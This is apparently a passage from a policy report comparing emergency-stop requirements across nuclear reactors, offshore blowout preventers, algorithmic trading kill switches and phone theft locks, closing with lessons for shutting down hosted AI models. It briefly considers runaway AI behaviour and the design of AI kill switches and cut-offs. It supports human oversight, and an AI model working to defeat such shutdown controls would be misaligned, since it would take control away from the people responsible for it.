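0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

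At one test a month, this would take almost 250 years. A single failure would raise the number of tests required to about 4,740.

| Tests in a row without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% or more |
| 35 | 8.2% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 1,000 | 0.3% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

Before Salem restarted, each new undervoltage attachment had to pass 25 tests at the factory and ten more on its breaker. By this calculation, passing all 35 tests could not rule out a failure rate of 8%. The company also promised to operate a breaker 2,000 times on a test bench, half of them with the undervoltage attachment. If Britain's proposed NC12 led to monthly shutdown exercises, 12 successes in a year would, by the same calculation, rule out only failure rates of 22% or more.

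The calculation is also valid only if every test resembles a real demand. A thousand trips of a clean, new breaker in a workshop are weak evidence that a dusty one will trip after ten years without lubrication. Testing can quickly reveal a bad system, but it can rarely prove that a system is reliable enough for a nuclear plant, so regulators also have to look at design and maintenance.

### A different way to stop the reactor

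The problem affected more than one plant and more than one model of breaker. NRC minutes from June 1983 mention trouble with other models at the McGuire and San Onofre plants. According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency had warned plant owners about closely related problems in bulletins in 1977 and 1979 and in a circular in 1981.

In July 1983 the NRC told plants with Westinghouse reactors, and plants with a similar Babcock & Wilcox design, to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. This made a stuck latch much less dangerous, but both devices still acted on the same breaker, so a jammed breaker could defeat both.

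The NRC went further in 1984 with a rule it had been working on before the failures at Salem, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (10 CFR 50.62). The rule addresses cases in which something foreseeable goes wrong at a plant and the reactor then fails to trip. It requires every pressurised water reactor to have equipment "diverse from the reactor trip system" that automatically starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine. Diverse equipment works differently enough that a fault in one system is unlikely to disable the other. The equipment must also be separate from the trip system, all the way from the sensors' output to the device that takes the action.

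This equipment limits the damage if the control rods fail to drop, but does not drop them itself. It does automatically what Salem's operators would have had about 90 seconds to do by hand. Reactors from Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, but not Westinghouse reactors like Salem's, also had to have a second system, of a different design, for cutting power to the rods. Boiling water reactors, the other main American type, needed a separate way to insert the rods, a system for injecting a neutron-absorbing solution, and automatic shutdown of the pumps that circulate water through the core.

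The rule still applies. It requires more than a second copy of the existing equipment, which could have the same worn latches.

### The blowout preventer

Drillers hold back oil and gas with heavy fluid and cement. If those fail, the last barrier is the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well. The Deepwater Horizon's preventer sat on the seabed. Its rubber rings and rams could seal the space around the drill pipe, and its blind shear ram could cut through the pipe with two blades and then seal the whole well.

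The crew normally operated the preventer from panels on the rig. The preventer also had an automatic emergency mode, known in the industry as a deadman system, in case an explosion destroyed its connection to the rig. Two control pods, one blue and one yellow, each contained two computers. The emergency mode started when the pods had lost power, signals and hydraulic pressure from the rig and could no longer communicate with each other. The computers then used batteries to open valves, which released pressurised fluid stored on the seabed to drive the blind shear ram shut. Any one of the four computers was supposed to be able to do this alone.

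The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) that both pods had faults before the accident. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The board believes the faulty wiring falsely signalled a loss of power and communications, which made the pod run its main battery flat.

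In the yellow pod, the valve for closing the blind shear ram in an emergency had two coils, and either coil could open the valve. But the valve was miswired, so when both coils received current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. This pod should therefore have failed as well. However, a small battery that powered one of the pod's computers was also failing, and the cold water on the seabed would have weakened it further. The board concluded that, because of the weak battery, only one coil received current, so its field was not cancelled and the valve opened.

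### How the well reopened

On the evening of April 20, 2010, oil and gas pushed up through the well and onto the rig. At about 9:43 the crew closed one of the preventer's rubber rings, but it leaked. Four minutes later they closed a pipe ram, which sealed the well. Gas already above the preventer kept rising to the rig, and the first explosion came at 9:49. A crew member then pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig, but nothing indicated that it worked.

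The explosion had probably cut the lines to the preventer and started the automatic mode. By then, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the drill pipe had buckled inside the preventer. Closing the pipe ram had left the pressure much higher inside the pipe than outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the pressure inside a slightly curved pipe pushes harder on the outer side of the curve because that side is longer. If the pressure difference is large enough, the pipe bends until it buckles.

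The blades were designed to cut a pipe centred in the preventer. They caught only part of this pipe and punctured it, so oil started flowing again minutes after the crew had stopped it.

Investigators disagree about this sequence. According to the trade magazine Drilling Contractor, earlier investigations assumed that the pipe had buckled days later. On April 22, a remotely operated vehicle triggered another function that closes the blind shear ram, so the blades could have first closed then. The board had results from a second, court-ordered round of tests that most earlier investigators had not seen, but it could not rule out every rival account. The wiring faults and the off-centre pipe do not depend on when the ram closed.

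### What the tests had exercised

The crew tested the preventer's main parts every week, but they closed the blind shear ram at low pressure with no pipe in it. The emergency mode used high pressure and a different valve, the one with the wiring fault. American rules did not require anyone to test the high-pressure function. They also did not require rigs that held their position with thrusters rather than anchors, like the Deepwater Horizon, to have a deadman system or to test one.

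The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had known about the problem since 2003, when consultants told it that operators had no way to check a deadman system. If a sensor or battery failed, operators would find out only when the system did not work in an emergency.

Cameron, which built the preventer, had a better test, a factory procedure that checked each of the four computers separately. Neither pod could have passed it in the condition investigators found. Transocean, which owned the rig, also told its staff to test rebuilt valves by energising both coils at once, which would have exposed the yellow pod's wiring fault. The board found no record that anybody had done so.

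Testing each coil on its own would have missed the fault, because the valve opened normally when only one was energised. The investigators drew the wrong conclusions about the valve from their first round of tests, because they believed their equipment was energising one coil when it was energising both, and vice versa.

The preventer also had a problem that no wiring check could have found. For most of the drilling, the crew used pipe 6⅝ inches wide, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut. At least one senior supervisor knew this. Transocean's solution was to cut the pipe with a second, stronger ram and then seal the well with the blind shear ram. A person could do this from the rig, but nobody had programmed the automatic mode to do it. The pipe in the preventer on April 20 was narrower, at 5½ inches, but if an explosion had come while the wider pipe was in place, the automatic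 mode might have failed even with perfect wiring and a straight pipe.

### The well control rules

After the accident, the government required rigs of this kind to have a deadman system and to test it both on the rig and on the seabed. It left open whether to require a second blind shear ram. BP, which operated the well, promised in 2011 to use two on each of its rigs held in place by thrusters in American waters, and repeated the promise in its 2012 guilty plea.

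The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the new offshore safety regulator, issued a much broader rule in April 2016. According to Harvard EELP's timeline, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, it changed the requirements for well design, cementing, monitoring and blowout preventers. Seabed preventers had to have two shear rams by 2021, and operators had until 2023 to add a mechanism that positions the pipe between the blades. Crews also had to be able to monitor the charge of the pods' batteries. These requirements correspond closely to the failures on the Deepwater Horizon.

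The first Trump administration ordered a review of the 2016 rule in 2017. Industry groups asked BSEE to drop every requirement that went beyond API 53, an American Petroleum Institute standard, according to *Rollback*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. BSEE did not go that far, but it relaxed the rule in May 2019. Operators no longer had to use inspection organisations approved by BSEE and could choose other independent third parties. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) presented the changes as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. By the time the changes appeared, BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule.

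In 2023, under President Biden, the same department said the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions", as quoted in Offshore's *Interior Department finalizes new Well Control Rule*. In August of that year, a new rule restored some of them. It required preventers that could close and seal a well against the largest inflow the well's design allows for. Operators had to start investigating a preventer failure within 90 days instead of 120, and send BSEE the qualifications of their outside certifiers for review.

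The second Trump administration reopened the rule, which BSEE (2025) listed for revision under an order calling for it to be suspended, revised or rescinded. In February 2026 the agency proposed going back to 120 days and letting operators submit a certifier's qualifications only on request. It accepted comments until March 25.

These changes are modest compared with the repeal of the seat-belt interlock. The 2026 proposal, as Harvard EELP describes it, mostly changes paperwork and deadlines. But the rule has changed direction with each administration since 2016, and some of its equipment deadlines were five to seven years away when BSEE issued it. A company that expected the next administration to relax the rule had a reason to delay buying equipment.

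### Testing, diversity and outside checks

The NRC responded to Salem by requiring plants to test the shunt trip and the undervoltage attachment separately. If a test operates both at once, a working shunt trip can hide a stuck latch. Plants also had to test safety equipment after maintenance and before returning it to service.

Offshore regulators were slower to apply this lesson. In 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a preventer with the Deepwater Horizon's wiring faults could still pass the new deadman tests. In the API 53 test, crews cut the power and hydraulic supply and watched whether the ram closed. One working computer out of four was enough to pass, so passing did not show that the system had any backup left. The industry later wanted BSEE to limit its requirements to API 53.

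A realistic test may also damage the equipment. Companies do not routinely test a ram by cutting pipe, because this can damage its blades. A Norwegian guideline sets a target of less than one failure in 100 for two of a preventer's other functions. Showing that a ram meets the same target for cutting pipe would take 299 successful cuts. Companies therefore rely on the manufacturer's tests and calculations, so it is important that the pipe in use matches the pipe the manufacturer tested.

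A second shear ram provides less diversity than the NRC's rule does for reactors. It helps if the first ram meets a thick joint between two lengths of pipe, because the second sits at a different height. But if the pipe has buckled across both rams, or the emergency mode can close only one of them, the second may fail for the same reason as the first. The second ram may also take the place of a pipe ram. A British review panel preferred to decide the number of rams well by well, and considered it more important to show that the preventer would work on demand. The 2016 requirement to position the pipe between the blades dealt more directly with the shared cause of failure.

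Outside experts were involved before both failures. A Westinghouse representative supervised the cleaning of Salem's breakers in January 1983, a month before they failed. In the weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, Transocean hired outsiders to assess the rig, but not to find out whether the blowout preventer's emergency mode worked. Their recommendations included applying paint, dealing with corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying the preventer's rubber rings.

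Britain, Norway and Australia already required independent verification of safety-critical offshore equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board favoured this approach but warned that without an active regulator it could become a useless exercise in which one company pays another to call its equipment safe. The operator chooses and pays the certifier, who may hesitate to demand expensive changes to equipment already in use. Under the 2026 proposal, BSEE would also no longer routinely see certifiers' qualifications, and might learn that a certifier was unqualified only after a preventer had failed.

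## Kill switches required in automated trading

Financial regulators already require firms to be able to stop software. Since January 2018, European law has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. American law has required stockbrokers since 2011 to control what their systems send to exchanges, although the rule does not mention a kill switch. Firms have still struggled to stop unwanted trades. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to halt a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London needed several attempts to cancel a mistaken order that was selling shares across Europe.

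### What a kill function stops

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the broker's algorithm splits this "parent" order into 200 "child" orders of 500 shares each and sends them to exchanges over the day. An exchange executes a child order immediately if somebody is willing to buy at the order's price. Otherwise the order rests on the exchange until a buyer turns up or the broker cancels it.

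To stop the sale, the broker has to block new orders and cancel the resting ones. If 60 child orders had already been filled and ten more were resting, the broker would cancel orders for 5,000 shares and never send the orders for another 65,000. The 30,000 shares already sold would stay sold, and if the sale was a mistake, the broker would have to buy them back at the new market price.

### The American Market Access Rule

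The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. Known as the Market Access Rule, it covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade their own money or let customers send orders through their connection. These firms must:

- have controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication;
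- keep a written description of the controls;
- review at least once a year whether the controls are effective;
- have the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Federal Register notice that published the rule, adds that the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Otherwise a customer could loosen the limits on its own trading. FINRA's *Market Access*, a list of examination findings from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that still relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Some did not know what their own limits were.

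### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year when Knight's system failed. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the company wrote new code for its order router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1, 2012. The router was the program that split parent orders into child orders.

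Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked when a parent order was complete, and it did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

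Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When trading began on August 1, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. The router responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of child orders, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

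The company had received warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies but not for the router.

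Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one repair attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg started on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and the technicians could then have looked for the fault without losing more money.

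#### The reviews and the certificate

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, that review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A smaller accident in October 2011 should have prompted a broader review. After a weekend disaster drill, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

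The annual certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was accidental. Correct wording would have changed nothing, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements all believed that Knight complied. A certificate makes a named person accountable, but its accuracy depends on the reviews that support it.

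Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The SEC's 2013 announcement described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Unlike Volkswagen, which profited from its defeat devices until regulators caught it, Knight had a strong financial reason to want a working stop. A larger fine would probably not have helped much, because the company did not know it had a problem.

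### The European duty

Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU.

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on any or all of the exchanges and other trading venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, because otherwise it could not cancel the orders from one source without cancelling all the others.

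In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that a large firm with many trading systems may combine switches and written procedures instead of connecting every system to a single button. One decision must still be able to result in the immediate withdrawal of every order, or any group of them.

Article 12 covers only cancelling orders, which would have achieved little at Knight because the router would have kept sending new ones. Other parts of RTS 6 address this by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm or a whole trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to plan how to manage the orders and positions left over. The system must also disable itself automatically after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

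RTS 6 is unusually specific about which staff must be able to stop trading and who must monitor it. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach somebody who does at all times. This is sensible because a trader may be reluctant to abandon a trade. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, and their screens must show alerts within five seconds. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

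Firms check their own compliance. Every year the risk management team assesses the firm's algorithms and controls and writes a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, examine the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must run this test without affecting the live system. That protects the market, but a test on a separate copy could miss a fault that exists only on the live machines, such as the old code on Knight's eighth server.

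If a firm's own switch fails, the exchange can cancel the orders. A companion standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to have their own kill function. They use it when a member is technically unable to delete its orders and asks for help, when erroneous duplicate orders appear, or after the venue or a regulator suspends a member. The venue's switch belongs to a different organisation and runs on different equipment, so it offers some of the diversity that nuclear regulators demanded after Salem.

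### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to a *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

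The trader then looked at one field to confirm the value. Because a price feed was down, the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. One of the warnings that followed also omitted the total value because market data was missing, so the same kind of fault weakened two checks.

Traders could override the soft blocks in Citigroup's order system but not the hard blocks. The system showed one trader 711 warnings of both kinds in a single box that displayed 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final box gave the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

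| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Each control stopped only part of the order. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup had introduced one at its equivalent desk in New York in 2013, but not in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

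Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. It would have sold much more by then if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Even so, the sales coincided with a fall in a major European share index of just over 4% from its previous close.

The people who should have raised the alarm did not realise that Citigroup was involved. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the substitute team normally watched orders from outside clients. The substitute team did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. While prices fell, its staff rang other desks and read the newswires to find out what was moving the market. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

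The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a risk screen showed an unexpected and rapidly growing position. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after selling began. Citigroup was selling about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so the last three and a half minutes may have added around $350 million in sales.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time. Citigroup had not tested a trade's full path through them, which could have revealed the gaps between systems. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million on a smaller error, partly because staff worked through alerts in sequence from a screen that did not rank them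 by size.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded the $48 million Citigroup lost on the trade. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The regulators penalised Citigroup for weak preventive controls and monitoring, and did not bring a separate charge over the several attempts at cancellation.

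### What supervisors have checked

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Their self-assessments had improved since a review in 2018, and all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6, had out-of-date policies, or did not document their testing procedures, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for a control. The review relied on the firms' own documents, a data request and meetings, and its published findings do not mention the kill function.

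The FCA's follow-up was light. Its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), shows that the FCA had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they would make the required progress. By September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests.

ESMA reached a less favourable conclusion in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). National regulators had examined firms' controls in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, and found that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing, which is not binding, advises firms to:

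- consider retesting an algorithm or trading system after any change to its kill switch logic;
- make sure they can suspend an algorithm bought from a vendor without the vendor's consent;
- make traders do something active to override a soft block, such as typing the order details again;
- check the running total of child orders against the parent order.

Knight's router lacked the last of these checks in 2012, and fourteen years later ESMA still thought it worth spelling out.

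RTS 6 does not require firms to send their validation reports to the regulator, so supervisors have to ask for them. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, announced in 2026 that it would request reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter. The FCA's review and ESMA's briefing do not report how often firms test the kill function, how long it takes, or how often it fails. RTS 6 has applied to European firms for nearly nine years, but the public still cannot tell how well their kill switches work.

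### What carries over to AI

ESMA's answer about the single button suits hosted AI models, which also run on many machines. A law could require a developer to be able to stop every copy it controls with one decision, and let the developer choose how to build that capability. The developer would first need an accurate list of those copies. Knight Capital lost track of what was running on one of its eight servers, and a popular AI model may run on thousands.

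OpenAI said in November 2026 that it could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but a legal deadline that started with that order would leave out most of the delay seen in the trading emergencies at Citigroup and Knight. Citigroup's trader took about eleven minutes to notice the problem, then at most three and a half to find the error and cancel the order. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but spent most of the time looking for the cause. RTS 6 is meant to shorten these delays with five-second alerts and automatic cut-offs.

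Automatic cut-offs are harder to design for AI than for trading. A trading position has a value in dollars, so a firm can set a limit and have software block any order that would exceed it. An AI developer can measure requests, computing power or the money an agent spends, and a cut-off based on those numbers would catch some runaway behaviour. But a single answer that helps someone build a weapon adds almost nothing to any of these totals. A person or another AI model has to judge whether the answer is dangerous, and will sometimes be wrong.

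AI also has no real equivalent of the exchange. Orders for listed shares pass through a limited number of venues, each of which can refuse or cancel an order. An AI model's answers go straight to its users, and its agents may deal with thousands of websites and companies. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment from an agent, but it sees only its own part of what the agent is doing. The closest substitute is the cloud operator, which SB 1047 would have given its own shutdown duty. However, some AI developers own their data centres, so the same company would control both the developer's kill switch and the operator's.

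California's bill also borrowed the signed annual statement from a senior executive, which H.R. 9917 omits. Knight's certificate suggests that the statement should give specifics rather than affirm general compliance, such as the date of the last full shutdown test, how long it took and which machines it covered. An executive could not sign that in good faith unless someone had run the test.

Knight Capital neglected its procedure for stopping its trading software even though its own money was at stake. A trading firm usually bears much of the loss when it cannot stop its software, but most of the harm from a runaway AI model could fall on people other than its developer.

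## Stolen phones and locked routers: control after the product has been sold

A trading firm owns the software it may have to stop, but a phone maker has already sold the phone by the time a lock is needed. To be useful, the lock must still work when a thief has the phone. California has required such a lock on new smartphones since July 2015. At about the same time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, began requiring makers of Wi-Fi routers to prevent anyone from reprogramming the radio to exceed its approved limits.

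A wiped phone has to contact its maker's servers before anyone can use it again, so the maker can refuse to reactivate it. A router works without contacting its maker, and many owners knew how to replace the software that limited its radio. One large manufacturer responded by blocking all outside software, including software that didn't affect the radio.

### California's phone lock

The California legislature passed the phone law, SB 962, in August 2014. The California Senate's *Advanced mobile communications devices* (2014), an analysis prepared for the final vote, lists San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, as the bill's source.

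The statute (California, 2017) covers smartphones manufactured from July 1, 2015 and sold new in the state. Each must come with a way to remotely disable calls, texts, apps and web browsing when the owner doesn't have the phone. The lock must survive a factory reset and the installation of an older operating system, and it must prevent anyone but the owner from reactivating the phone on a mobile network. Emergency calls must still work, and an owner who recovers the phone must be able to restore it.

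The phone only has to prompt the owner to enable the lock during setup, although accounts of the law often describe the lock as on by default. The owner can decline or turn it off later. Letting owners choose avoided the kind of resentment that ended the seat-belt interlock, but it also leaves some phones unprotected.

The penalty applies to retailers, which may owe $500 to $2,500 for each phone they knowingly sell without the lock. Only the state's Attorney General, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue. When hackers defeat the lock, the retailer is liable only if the manufacturer had already warned it that no software patch or other solution could fix the weakness.

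SB 962 requires no test or certificate, and nobody has to report how often thieves get past the lock. A prosecutor could easily check whether a new phone offers the lock, but would need information held mostly by the phone companies to find out whether it still works after a theft.

### Why wiping the phone does not remove the lock

The phone companies keep the record of the lock on their own servers, because a thief could erase a setting stored only on the phone by wiping the device.

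Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in 2013. Gary Davis, an Apple director, described the process to British MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). When someone turns on a wiped iPhone, it contacts Apple's servers, which check the IMEI, a serial number that identifies the phone's modem, and look for signs that the phone has been disguised as a different one. Apple and the mobile network then decide whether to activate it. If the previous owner had turned on Activation Lock, the phone stays locked until someone signs in to that owner's account. Android phones have a similar feature, which requires the previous owner's Google password after a reset.

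A thief can change what is on the phone but not what is on Apple's servers. The owner hardly notices the lock. According to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025), it turns on automatically with Find My, the company's service for locating lost devices, which more than 90% of British users have enabled. By contrast, a third of American drivers with a seat-belt interlock said somebody had disabled it.

### The figures from three cities

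In February 2015, officials in San Francisco, New York and London said phone theft had fallen a lot since Apple introduced its lock. MacSurfer's *Kill switches 'cut thefts' in London, New York and San Francisco* gives the most detail.

| City | Fall in iPhone robberies | Fall in all phone robberies |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 40% | 27% |
| New York | 25% | 16% |
| London | Not given separately | 38% for smartphones |

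London also reported a 40% fall in smartphone thefts between the year to October 2013 and the following year. The American figures covered the start of 2013 to the end of 2014, but Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) describes the iPhone figures as covering the 12 months after Apple added the lock in September 2013, so the period is uncertain.

Gascón, London's mayor Boris Johnson and New York's attorney general Eric Schneiderman released the numbers, and they had also led an initiative that pressed phone companies to adopt the lock. Gascón was behind the California bill as well. None of the three was a neutral judge of what had caused the fall, though this does not make the police figures wrong.

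Robbery was also falling for other reasons. Fortune (2014) reported that New York's iPhone robberies fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014, while all robberies fell by 10%. If iPhone robberies would otherwise have followed the general trend, the lock accounted for only about half of their fall. More policing or greater care by owners could also have contributed.

Comparing brands gives the best evidence that the lock mattered. Samsung did not offer a kill switch until April 2014. While iPhone robberies fell in New York, thefts of Samsung devices rose by 40%. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in the six months after Apple's announcement, and Samsung robberies rose by 12%. A general fall in crime would not explain the rise for Samsung, although growing sales of its phones might explain part of it. The comparison also suggests that some thieves switched to Samsung phones,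 in which case the fall in iPhone robberies overstates the benefit to the public.

None of these figures measures the effect of SB 962, because the officials announced them five months before its requirements applied. NDTV pointed out at the time that thefts in California were already falling because some manufacturers had installed locks before the law required them. The prospect of a mandate may have led manufacturers to act sooner. Google and Microsoft promised kill switches in June 2014, while the bill was before the legislature.

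Later evidence on the mandate itself is thin. Dion Price, chief executive of Trustonic, which locks phones for mobile operators and retailers, told the British committee that California's rule had cut the crime by about half before the effect "petered out gradually over time". He blamed the lack of a central body to manage the locks. Price's company sells a centrally managed system, and he gave the committee no data on California.

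### Thefts rose again in London

London's improvement did not last. The Metropolitan Police told the committee that people reported about 64,000 stolen phones in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024. About 80% of the phones stolen in London were Apple devices, more than a decade after Apple introduced its lock. A stolen phone still sold on the street for £300 to £400.

The police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked which countries they had come back online in. The police concluded that about 75% of stolen phones went abroad, with 28% going to Algeria and 28% to China and Hong Kong.

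Stolen phones went abroad partly because mobile networks block them unevenly. A network can refuse service to any phone whose identification number (IMEI) is on a shared blocklist, which works fairly well in Britain. But police said the industry body behind the list covered only about 10% of operators worldwide, with large gaps in Africa, the Middle East and East Asia. Thieves could get around the block by selling phones in countries whose networks did not use the list. One smuggling group sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*.

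A server lock should not have this weakness, because a wiped iPhone has to contact Apple in Algiers just as it does in London. Yet the police believed that most of the exported phones were back in use. There are several ways this could happen:

- The owner had never turned the lock on.
- The thief had watched the owner type the passcode, or had tricked the owner into revealing the account password.
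- The thief had exploited a flaw in the phone's software. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, accepted that such flaws occur and said the company had recently strengthened Android's protection.

A phone may also come online without becoming usable, because a locked phone has to contact the server before the server can refuse it. The police sample is therefore more reliable evidence of where the phones went than of how many worked there.

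Some thieves do not need a working phone because they can sell its parts. Apple argued that the parts together can be worth more than the phone, and that a phone nobody can reactivate will probably be stripped. Since October 2024, Apple has extended Activation Lock to spare parts. A part from a locked iPhone still works in another iPhone, but the phone being repaired displays a warning and some features work less well.

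Even a perfect activation lock would not stop the trade in parts, so the size of that trade matters. Apple called the market potentially significant but gave no figure. Price estimated that 7% to 9% of stolen devices worldwide end up as parts. The police told the committee that about 75% of the exported phones in their sample were reconnected and used overseas, which also suggests that thieves do not dismantle most of them. Even so, better activation locks would presumably push more phones into the parts trade.

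A lock that only lowers the resale value of stolen phones may not reduce theft in proportion. Katarina Zotovic, an analyst at the security firm S-RM, warned the committee that organised gangs might respond by stealing more phones. She thought stolen phones might have to lose all their resale value.

### The British argument over a second lock

Since October 2023 the Metropolitan Police had been asking Apple and Google for a different kind of block, in which their servers would refuse any phone whose IMEI had been reported stolen. Unlike Activation Lock, this block would not depend on the owner turning it on and keeping a password secret, so a thief who persuaded the owner to reveal the password would still have a useless phone.

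Apple's main objection was the risk of fraud. Davis said that more than 1,000 people a month impersonated Apple's customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts, and he feared that someone could maliciously have another person's phone disabled. When the police raised this concern with Vodafone, which already blocked stolen phones on its network, the company reported no significant abuse. A mistaken block can also be reversed. Wingrove said that Google could already lock a phone through its owner's account, and that using the networks' blocklist for this purpose would need agreement across the industry.

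Several MPs suspected a commercial motive. The police put the cost of replacing London's stolen phones at about £50 million a year, and some of that money goes to phone manufacturers. Davis denied that Apple benefited. The incentives differ from Knight Capital's, since a phone company does not bear the loss when its lock fails. By the end of the hearing, Davis had said that Apple was considering how to introduce IMEI blocking.

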